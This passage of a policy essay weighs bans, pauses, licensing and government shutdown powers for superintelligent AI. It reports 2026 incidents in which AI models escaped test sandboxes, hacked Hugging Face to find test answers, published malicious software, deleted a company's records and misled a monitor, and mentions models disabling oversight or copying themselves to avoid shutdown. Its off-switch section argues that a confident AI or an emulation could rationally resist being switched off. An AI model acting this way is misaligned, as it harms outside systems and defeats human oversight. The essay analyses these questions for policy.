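| Pause in the Sanders bill | Work stops until a new department has staff and rules | Weak |
| Charters in the Sanders bill | Developers submit a plan and win approval before release | Strong |
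| Bans in the Sanders bill and the British draft | Nobody builds superintelligence | Stricter than the strong form |

The bans are stricter than the strong form of the precautionary principle because they would apply even to systems proven safe. A drug company can sell a drug once its trials succeed, but a developer who proved that a superintelligence was safe would still be committing a crime by building it.

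One defense of acting early is that the harm is practically certain. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel writes that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, nobody will control it and it will resist shutdown. If he is right, he doesn't need the precautionary principle. If uncontrollable superintelligence is only a serious possibility, the principle supports banning superintelligence until somebody proves it safe, which is roughly what the 2025 Statement calls for.

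In The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno suggests something closer to the charters. AI companies would have to assess the implications before taking critical steps, much as reviewers examine a drug trial before it starts. He points out that many rules covered biological experiments that might accidentally produce an unusually intelligent animal, but none covered engineering that might produce a superhuman machine. However, nobody knows how to test superintelligence on a few dozen people first, as researchers can with a new drug.

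### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Moreno wants the review to come first because a recall might be useless once a superhuman machine exists. If a government delays a cure, people can still have it later, but humanity can't recover from extinction. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this difference matters with the example of developing wild land. An owner who leaves the land alone can still build on it next year, after learning more about its worth, but can't restore the wilderness after building. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

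Suppose there is an 80% chance that people could control superintelligence and a 20% chance that they couldn't. Score the benefits of a controllable superintelligence at 100 points, a catastrophe at −300, and a world without superintelligence at 0. Launching today is then worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 points,

which is better than never launching. But people could also wait ten years, at a cost of 10 of the 100 points in lives and lost progress. If research during that time revealed whether they could control the system, they would launch only if they could, and waiting would be worth

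0.8 × 90 = 72 points.

If researchers learned nothing, people would face the same gamble ten years later, and waiting would be worth only 12 points. If the chance that research settles the question is k, waiting is worth 12 + 60k points, which is better than launching today whenever k is above about 13%.

The result depends on the catastrophe being irreversible. If people could switch off a failed superintelligence after losing 10 points instead of 300, launching today would be worth 78 points, more than the 72 for waiting. Societies handle most inventions this way, as when they let people use cars and added seat belts later.

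A permanent ban is worth 0 points in this example, because nobody acts on what researchers learn. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports a pause much better than a ban, unless legislators would reliably repeal the ban once the evidence improved. Irreversibility also gives people interested in mind uploading another reason to choose preservation first, since a destroyed brain can't be restored.

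The argument's main weakness is its assumption that humanity can later make up for everything lost during the delay, including the lives of patients who die waiting. Those deaths are irreversible too, which is why launching can be the better choice in Bostrom's expected-lifespan models even when the risk is large.

### Joy, Kurzweil, More and Sunstein

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made much the same argument in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, but he thought small groups might be able to misuse these technologies with little more than knowledge, and that what they made could copy itself. He concluded that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain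 kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was America's decision to abandon biological weapons. He also doubted that a person downloaded into a machine would still be the same person, or even human.

Joy had begun to worry after a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines and live indefinitely. Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real. But in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he argued that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian state, deprive sick people of cures, and drive the work underground, where less responsible people would do it. He accepted only narrow restrictions, such as a rule against building tiny machines that can reproduce in the wild. Still, the two men's views overlapped, and in October 2005 they wrote a joint article in the New York Times condemning the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome.

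Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment depends on separating dangerous work from useful work. The British draft's restrictions on precursor skills are an attempt at this, whereas the American pause covers every large model. But because programming and hacking skills overlap, even narrow relinquishment can restrict much ordinary software.

In 2004 the philosopher Max More, who later ran the cryonics organisation Alcor, proposed a "proactionary principle" to replace the precautionary principle. He holds that because the freedom to innovate is so valuable, people who want to restrict a technology should have to prove their case. In his view, they should rely on science instead of popular fears, count the benefits a restriction would lose, and treat natural dangers such as disease as seriously as man-made ones.

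More is right that restrictions have costs, and a supporter of weak precaution can agree with him, because nobody can judge whether a measure is cost-effective without counting its costs. His burden of proof is harder to accept, because conclusive evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone might come only after it had begun to do so.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong precaution for a different reason. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk of serious harm. Applied consistently, strong precaution would forbid superintelligence because it might end humanity, and would also forbid banning it because the ban might leave people without protection from other dangers. The reply to Miotti in Persuasion lists asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and mass starvation as dangers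 AI might help prevent. Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

He does accept some forms of precaution. In a 2006 article, "Irreversible and Catastrophic", he defended narrower principles under which a society makes reasonable sacrifices to avoid a catastrophe or keep its options open. The two-stage example uses similar reasoning, so his objection weakens the case for a pause less than it weakens the claim that developers must prove perfect safety. Whether the sacrifices required by a pause are reasonable depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and the AI incidents of 2026 provided some new evidence about that.

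### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, reported an unusually automated break-in. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, as Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. The models were supposed to be in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face because it seemed likely to have the test answers. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part in the attacks. Booth reports that the breach was serious but did limited immediate damage.

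OpenAI changed its explanation over the following weeks. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI first saw mainly a security problem, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. On 26 August OpenAI said that its largest planned training run was on hold, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. A week later, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In the announcement, the sponsors complained that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had promised to stop if their systems became unsafe but had taken no meaningful steps to back this up. This was unfair to OpenAI, which had put a training run on hold, although it could restart the run whenever it liked.

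Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during hacking tests. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as part of the exercise, and deleted some of the company's records.

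Anthropic first described the incidents as "closer to operational failures", because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It then reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model generally carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up. A third model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

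Some of the investigation's findings were reassuring. The models never hid what they had done, coordinated with one another or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

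### Were these only failures of test security?

Many security specialists think the incidents were mostly human error. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian news report, quotes several who blame OpenAI's set-up, including the researcher Martin Boone, who says an isolated test should have no physical connection to the internet. Horatau (2026) also argues, in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, that engineers have known for decades that sandboxes fail, and that OpenAI put a model trained to exploit weaknesses into one that wasn't designed for hostile code. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the same outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents. Its involvement in all three also suggests a problem with the tests.

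The social scientist Hannes Cools told The Korea Times in *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) that talk of a rogue AI deflects some of the blame from OpenAI, since people chose to switch off the safeguards. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a conservative commentary on an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, adds that OpenAI's engineers saw the model exploiting a weakness and let it continue. The sponsors of the American bill claim that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Both accounts could be true if the engineers noticed an early step without realising where it would lead.

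The sceptics are right that better isolation would have prevented most of these incidents. Anthropic believes its four would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But bad isolation can't explain a fifth, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

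Astral Codex Ten accepts that OpenAI's models were in a sense doing what they were told, but argues that AI researchers have always expected misalignment to look like this. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI turns the whole world into paperclips because it was told to make as many as possible. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stresses that the system set no high-level goals of its own and was only trying to cheat on a test. He still expects more incidents and wants companies to slow down or pause.

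If the cause was careless engineering, a law on how companies test their models would be a much less restrictive remedy than a ban. Supporters of a ban can answer that the careless engineers worked for some of the world's leading AI companies, and the same companies would test the first superintelligence. This is a good argument for outside supervision, but it supports a ban only if supervised engineers would also make a fatal mistake, and nothing that happened in 2026 can show that.

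The incidents are more informative about whether developers would notice a danger in time. Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident even afterwards, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. Suppose, in the two-stage example, that ten years of research always recognised a safe system but wrongly cleared a dangerous one a quarter of the time. Waiting would then be worth

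0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 300 = 57 points,

down from 72 but still far above the 20 for launching today.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Those asked about the next 100 years gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14.4% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave 0.38%.

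Prominent individuals disagree far more. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk below 0.01%, Hinton at 10–20%, and Yudkowsky above 95%. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Discussion doesn't seem to narrow the disagreement much. The tournament's organisers later had forecasters who were worried about AI debate sceptics at length, and afterwards the worried group's median was still 20% and the sceptics' 0.12%.

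Some of the spread exists because people are answering different questions. Survey respondents estimated how likely a catastrophe is overall, whereas a legislator considering a ban needs to know how likely it is if somebody builds superintelligence. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe this century, and a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence, implies a risk of about 10% if they do. Both surveys also predate the 2026 incidents, though those may not have changed informed opinion much. Barry (2026) notes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that experts and benchmarks had already indicated that the models could carry out such an attack.

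In the two-stage example with perfect research, waiting ten years is worthwhile if the risk is above about 3.2%. Taken at face value, the superforecasters' estimate would favour launching now, the median researcher's would favour waiting, and the tournament's AI specialists' would be close to the threshold. People who agree about the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about a pause, because they may differ on how bad a catastrophe would be. The example's value of −300 points for a catastrophe was arbitrary. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations might choose −3,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.33%, and then even the superforecasters' estimate would favour waiting.

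### Resilience instead of prohibition

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the choice between racing ahead and holding AI back. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change, a view Narayanan and Kapoor set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on restricting access to them.

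They would reform institutions and make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In medicine, they would look for ways to speed up drug testing rather than wait for superintelligence to cure everything or accept slow trials as unavoidable. They accept that slowing AI down can provide useful time, but they object to protecting the status quo for its own sake.

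The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of resilience, with mixed results. Albergotti thinks it undermines the hope that people can use friendly AI to fight hostile AI. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion and used a Chinese open model against it. The Korea Times reports that Thomas Wolf, one of the company's founders, concluded that defenders need access to nearly the best models within hours or even minutes. More than 100 companies have since signed a call for collective defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, though 80,000 Hours notes that the call contains no binding commitments.

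Resilience is worth having whether or not the bills pass, because hospitals and power companies need protection from models that already exist. It can replace a ban only if people would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence and have time to respond. Kapoor and colleagues have some reason to expect that time, because when they tested leading AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, which could give governments some warning if AI begins to improve itself faster than institutions can adapt.

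## How governments could order an AI system shut down

Unlike a ban, a shutdown power lets medical research continue until something goes wrong. But it only works if somebody notices the danger in time and the system stops.

The two-stage example about launching superintelligence gives an idea of how reliable the power would have to be. Launching today was worth 20 points if nobody could stop a failed system, and 78 if people could always switch it off cheaply. If a shutdown works with probability q, launching today is worth

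20 + 58q points.

Waiting ten years for research that settles the question was worth 72 points, so launching today is better only if q, the chance that the switch works, is above about 90%. A switch that works 80% of the time could not replace a pause, although it would still be very valuable. Governments can also combine a pause with a switch, as ControlAI's draft of the British superintelligence bill does.

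### The order against Anthropic

A US government order under export law has already led one company to switch off its best models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without an export licence. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department about jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all users worldwide.

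Anthropic said it had examined a demonstration of the trick and found only minor weaknesses, similar to those in other companies' models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Two weeks after the order, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

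The order shows that a government can stop a model very quickly when one cooperative company holds every copy. It also shows that an improvised power can be clumsy, since an order about foreigners cut off Americans too. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, objects that officials had to rely on legally questionable powers not designed for AI, and that Anthropic got no due process. It takes no side on whether the order was wise.

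### Who raises the alarm

Most proposals rely on developers to report their own problems. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give companies 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The sponsors of the Sanders bill say OpenAI took two weeks to notice an attack. If a company took that long and then used all 15 days, the government would learn of the attack about four weeks after it began.

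Under the Kill Switch Act, the government might not hear about an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. The Act counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system that the company offers to others, but the attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, and their press release presents the bill as a response, so this gap looks like a drafting mistake. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text of Obernolte and Trahan's bill, avoids the gap by counting any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident.

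ControlAI's draft depends less on companies' honesty because government inspectors could enter a developer's premises and test its AI system themselves. They could also forbid the developer from watching the tests or keeping the results, so that it couldn't train its next model to pass them. In the European Union, a panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission to a dangerous general-purpose model, and the Commission can then evaluate it.

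The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before the companies released them or even used them internally (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). This seems the best way to catch a problem that starts inside a laboratory, but evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its optimism.

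### The evidence and the signature

The British draft has two kinds of shutdown order. The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice to a company that had broken the law, or seemed likely to, if its work was adding to the risk of superintelligence. An emergency direction would not require a breach. The Home Secretary would need to reasonably believe that the direction was necessary and that one of a system's precursor skills, such as hacking, had reached or was approaching a level that materially threatened national security. The Home Secretary would also have to state the evidence in the direction, and consider both its effect on the company's lawful work and whether a milder measure would be enough.

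The FRONTIER Act sets a more specific standard. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Anthropic has pitched its own draft bill, which uses the same figures, to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

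If testers found that a model could break into hospital networks without help, but nobody had tried to use it that way, the Home Secretary could probably shut the model down at once under the British standard. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to show that a disaster was both foreseeable and imminent, which would be hard until somebody had started planning an attack. The British standard would stop a greater number of dangerous systems early, but also more harmless ones.

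| Power | Who could order a stop | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| British draft, suspension notice | Home Secretary | An actual or likely breach that adds to the risk of superintelligence |
| British draft, emergency direction | Home Secretary | A precursor skill that threatens national security |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A system that can cause catastrophic harm |
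| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | A serious and immediate danger |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage |

A minister can act faster than a court, but a judge has less to gain from punishing a company. Under Anthropic's draft, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing letting the government block a release and the company then challenge the decision in court, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Blocking the release first suits an emergency better, provided the court hears the case within days. Judges can approve search warrants overnight, but they would need longer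 to understand why a model is dangerous.

### Who has to obey

Under the British draft, an emergency direction about a system would go to whoever developed or operates it. This power does not seem to cover a data centre that only rents out computers. The data centre could be given a suspension notice only if it had broken the law itself or seemed likely to. If a developer had lost control of its system, or nobody knew who was running it, the Home Secretary might have no clear power to get the machines turned off.

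The data-centre amendment from Sobel and ControlAI would fill this gap. More than ten MPs from several parties support it. It would be most useful when the developer can't or won't help, but it would also affect everyone else who uses the data centre.

A shutdown order works only if the company is able to carry it out. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a way to shut down a model, and every copy under their control, before starting any training that cost more than $100 million. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. After the controversy, state legislators moved towards transparency rules and put less emphasis on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's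 later law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

The Kill Switch Act would bring back the duty to keep a working off switch, this time nationally. Companies would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, so that the government could match its response to the danger (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. Defying a British direction could mean up to two years in prison.

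The American bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If an operator offers a system to others, the bill would apply only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model would have no such earnings, so unless regulators treated it as a version of an older system, the law might not cover it during its first months, when people know least about what it can do.

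The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that a human supervisor can stop them safely. This duty won't apply before December 2027. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make developers of general-purpose models restrict, withdraw or recall them from the EU market. It can fine developers that refuse up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would not switch off copies running elsewhere.

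### How long an order lasts

A British emergency direction could last up to six months. The Home Secretary could renew it for another six months, any number of times, after reviewing the danger and giving Parliament written reasons, but Parliament would not have to vote. A suspension notice could last longer because the draft sets no maximum. The draft also doesn't require a report to Parliament for a suspension notice.

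The draft gives no right of appeal against either order. A company could still seek judicial review, but the court would normally decide whether the minister had acted lawfully and rationally, not whether the system was dangerous. An independent technical tribunal could decide whether it was, and requiring a ruling within a week or two would keep a mistaken order from lasting long.

The draft also sets no conditions that a company must meet to restart its system. The order ends when the minister withdraws it or lets it expire. In June, Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, and negotiation favors companies with good connections. A fairer rule would let the company restart once it had fixed the fault and an outside evaluator had repeated the test that revealed it.

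The system could also return gradually, as Mythos 5 did. Sam Altman objected at the time to "the government picking the customers". He has a point, since early access to the best model is worth a lot of money. But someone has to decide who goes first, and a hospital defending itself against hackers has a better claim than most businesses.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process and "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start, as Hashim and colleagues point out. During that time, the government could stop a model but might lack the evaluators needed to judge whether to do so.

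### Licences and outside evaluators

If an AI system needs a licence, it stays off until somebody approves it, so the government doesn't have to rush to prove that it is dangerous. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models before the political mood changed. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, to require government testing before release.

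The strictest licensing bill before Congress is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December 2026. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test the models. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal, which is not yet a bill, goes further. AI companies would need a public charter, renewable every ten years, and Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Having politicians vote on individual companies seems likely to encourage lobbying.

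The FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive, although licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers. Under the July text, a developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could argue that a small risk was acceptable because the model would help cure cancer. The British draft, by contrast, rules out good intentions as a defence to its intentional offence. Patients might gain from the American approach, but an evaluator would have to weigh a speculative cure against a speculative disaster. Trahan has since revised the bill, but it still would not set binding federal safety standards.

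For now, American companies are subject only to a voluntary agreement at the federal level. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip company Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that includes internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". If auditors found a dangerous system and the company ignored them, a court could not punish the company for breaking the accord.

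On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed giving the government authority to block unsafe models and placing independent evaluators inside companies. He also suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough. A waiting period would give evaluators time to raise an alarm while the model was still inside the company, when a shutdown is most likely to work.

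### Would an AI let people stop it?

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when an AI would have a reason to accept being switched off. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to a human and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

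Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. The robot's options are then worth:

- 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 if it acts at once
- 0 if it switches itself off
- 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6 if it waits for the human to decide

Waiting is best because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. If the action's value is U, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than zero or the average of U. The robot therefore loses nothing on average by leaving the switch alone.

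But the advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and human mistakes can eliminate it. In the example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 14e, which is better than doing nothing as long as e is below 43%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. The robot then does better to ignore a human who is wrong more than about 10% of the time. If it is 99% sure, the limit is about 2%. An AI that understood people very well might therefore see little point in obeying an official who is tired and prone to mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and human error.

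An AI may also know something that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this can give the AI reason to avoid a shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose an AI is deleting files from a power company's computers. An engineer who sees only the deletions would stop it. If the AI knows that the files are malicious software, it serves the engineer better by continuing, even though the engineer can't tell this from sabotage.

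The result fails completely if the AI doesn't share the human's goals, because the human's judgment is then of no use to it. Supporters of a ban fear this case most. A model trained to respect its developer's wishes also might not obey a government order. In controlled tests, some advanced models have tried to disable oversight or copy themselves to other servers to avoid being shut down, according to a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

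The game is therefore a good guide to how developers should want an AI to reason, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular system will stop when a government orders it to. Regulators should require switches that work without the model's cooperation, such as a way to cut its power or network connection. Even these work only if the model hasn't already copied itself elsewhere.

### What a false alarm costs

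Real emergencies will probably be rare, so most alarms could be false even if the tests are good. Suppose there is one real emergency in 1,000 weeks, and a monitoring system detects 95% of emergencies but also raises an alarm in 1% of harmless weeks. Over about 19 years it would raise roughly 11 alarms, and the chance that any one of them was real would be

0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99) = 8.7%.

If the government shut the system down after every alarm, and each shutdown of a truly dangerous system prevented $1 billion of damage, the policy would pay for itself only if a shutdown cost less than about $87 million. A system that earns $500 million a year would lose about $25 million in sales over 18 days, the length of the June order. One that earns $20 billion a year would lose $986 million, passing the $87 million limit in less than two days. Lost sales are only a rough measure of the cost, because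 customers may lose much more than they would have paid. Any of these sums would be small compared with a risk of human extinction.

The Kill Switch Act's graduated responses are one of its best features. Instead of immediately ordering a full shutdown, officials could slow the system, disconnect it from the internet or block its most dangerous skill for a day while experts investigate. If the experts identified nine out of ten false alarms in that time, the government would order only about one mistaken shutdown every 19 years.

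Even a badly used shutdown power would probably harm medical research less than a pause would. About 20 interruptions of 18 days each would add up to a one-year pause, and researchers could usually switch to another company's model. But this advantage depends on orders being short. An emergency direction against every leading model, renewed once, could amount to a one-year pause without a vote in Parliament.

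Shutting down a data centre could quickly harm patients. Hospitals keep records, scans and prescriptions on rented computers, sometimes in the same buildings that run AI. In July 2022 a heatwave knocked out two data centres serving Guy's and St Thomas', one of London's largest hospital trusts. Staff went back to pen and paper, and some systems took weeks to recover. A minister who cut the power to a large commercial data centre could disrupt many hospitals at once without warning.

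ControlAI's draft would require the government to plan how to keep essential services running if somebody built a superintelligence, and to rehearse the plan every six months. The plan should also cover damage caused by the government's own shutdown orders. Data centres could put AI chips on separate power and network connections, so that engineers could switch off the chips without shutting down hospital records. This would cost money, and it would not help a hospital whose doctors relied on the AI itself.

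### Political abuse and copies out of reach

A minister who can shut down a company's main product can also threaten to do so. When the Commerce Department issued the June order, Anthropic was already in court against the same administration. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). A federal court in California has since found one version of the designation to be illegal retaliation for the company's speech, although an appeals court upheld another. Nobody has shown that the June order was also retaliation, but a company in that position has reason to suspect it and might hesitate to criticise the government again.

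Requiring written evidence, a short time limit and a quick hearing before a judge would make the shutdown power harder to abuse, but it wouldn't help if the government refused to act. Trump regards AI as vital to the stock market, so he might leave a dangerous system running. The law could therefore let a court order a shutdown at the request of independent evaluators or a state. Florida is already trying something similar. It wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

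A shutdown order can't stop copies that the government can't reach. The June order worked worldwide because Anthropic had not released its models for download. Once a developer has done that, there may be thousands of copies that nobody can recall. The British draft's offences also cover only activities in the United Kingdom, so a company could ignore a direction about a system it ran entirely abroad. A shutdown power is therefore most useful against a new system on a few known computers, and becomes less useful with each new copy.

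### Switching off an emulation

Suppose the dangerous system is an emulation of a woman who worked as a hacker, and the emulation has learned to break into power stations. Under the British draft, the Home Secretary could order her owner to stop running her. If she is conscious, the order might suspend or even kill a person, depending on how the engineers carried it out.

If they saved her complete state before stopping the program, she could continue later from the same moment. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and those patients usually wake up with their memories and personalities intact, which suggests that a pause in brain activity need not be fatal. But if the Home Secretary renewed the direction nine times, she would miss five years of her daughter's life.

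Cutting the power without warning would be worse. If the company backed her up once a day and ran her at 100 times normal speed, she could lose up to 100 days of experience. Someone who thinks a person survives as long as somebody continues their memories might compare this to amnesia, while someone who thinks each running program is a separate person might say that the woman who lived those 100 days had died and the backup was somebody else. If the engineers then deleted the backup, she would be dead on either view.

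She would also have a reason to resist that the robot in the off-switch game lacks. Suppose she faces the same uncertain action, worth +10 or −20, but being switched off is itself as bad for her as losing D points. Waiting for a human decision is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × D = 6 − 0.4D,

and acting at once is still worth −2. She should wait only if D is below 20. A legal guarantee that someone would restart her could make D small, whereas the threat of deletion could make it enormous. Protecting her life would therefore make everyone else safer too, because she would have less reason to escape.

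The British draft contains part of such a guarantee, because a preservation notice could require the company to keep the emulation's file while officials investigate. But the notice would not prevent her destruction, which normally follows a conviction. The draft also requires the Home Secretary to consider how an emergency direction would affect the lawful activities of the "person" who receives it. That person is the company that owns the emulation, so nobody would have to consider the effect on her.

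A law that took emulated people into account would treat a shutdown order more like detention than like seizing equipment. Engineers would save the emulated person's state before stopping her, and a guardian could challenge the order in court. Where possible, engineers would instead disconnect her from the internet and leave her running, which would harm her much less and still remove most of the danger if she were a hacker. Such care would be almost impossible if the order covered a whole data centre. If the building ran 100 emulations and only one was dangerous, the other 99 would stop as well.

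## Whether bans hold across borders and over time

A ban that merely moves the work to another country prevents no catastrophe, and patients may still lose some medical progress. Opponents of the American bill expect China to carry on the work. Trump said in his UN speech that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has said that if "killer robots" are inevitable, he would rather they were American than Chinese, according to Common Dreams (2026).

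How strong this objection is depends on whether anyone could control superintelligence. If nobody could, a country would gain nothing by building it first, which is roughly what Casar means by "No one can win the AI arms race." An American ban still wouldn't protect Americans from a disaster that started in China, but racing wouldn't either. If the builder could control it, the objection is much stronger, because one government might then be able to dominate all the others.

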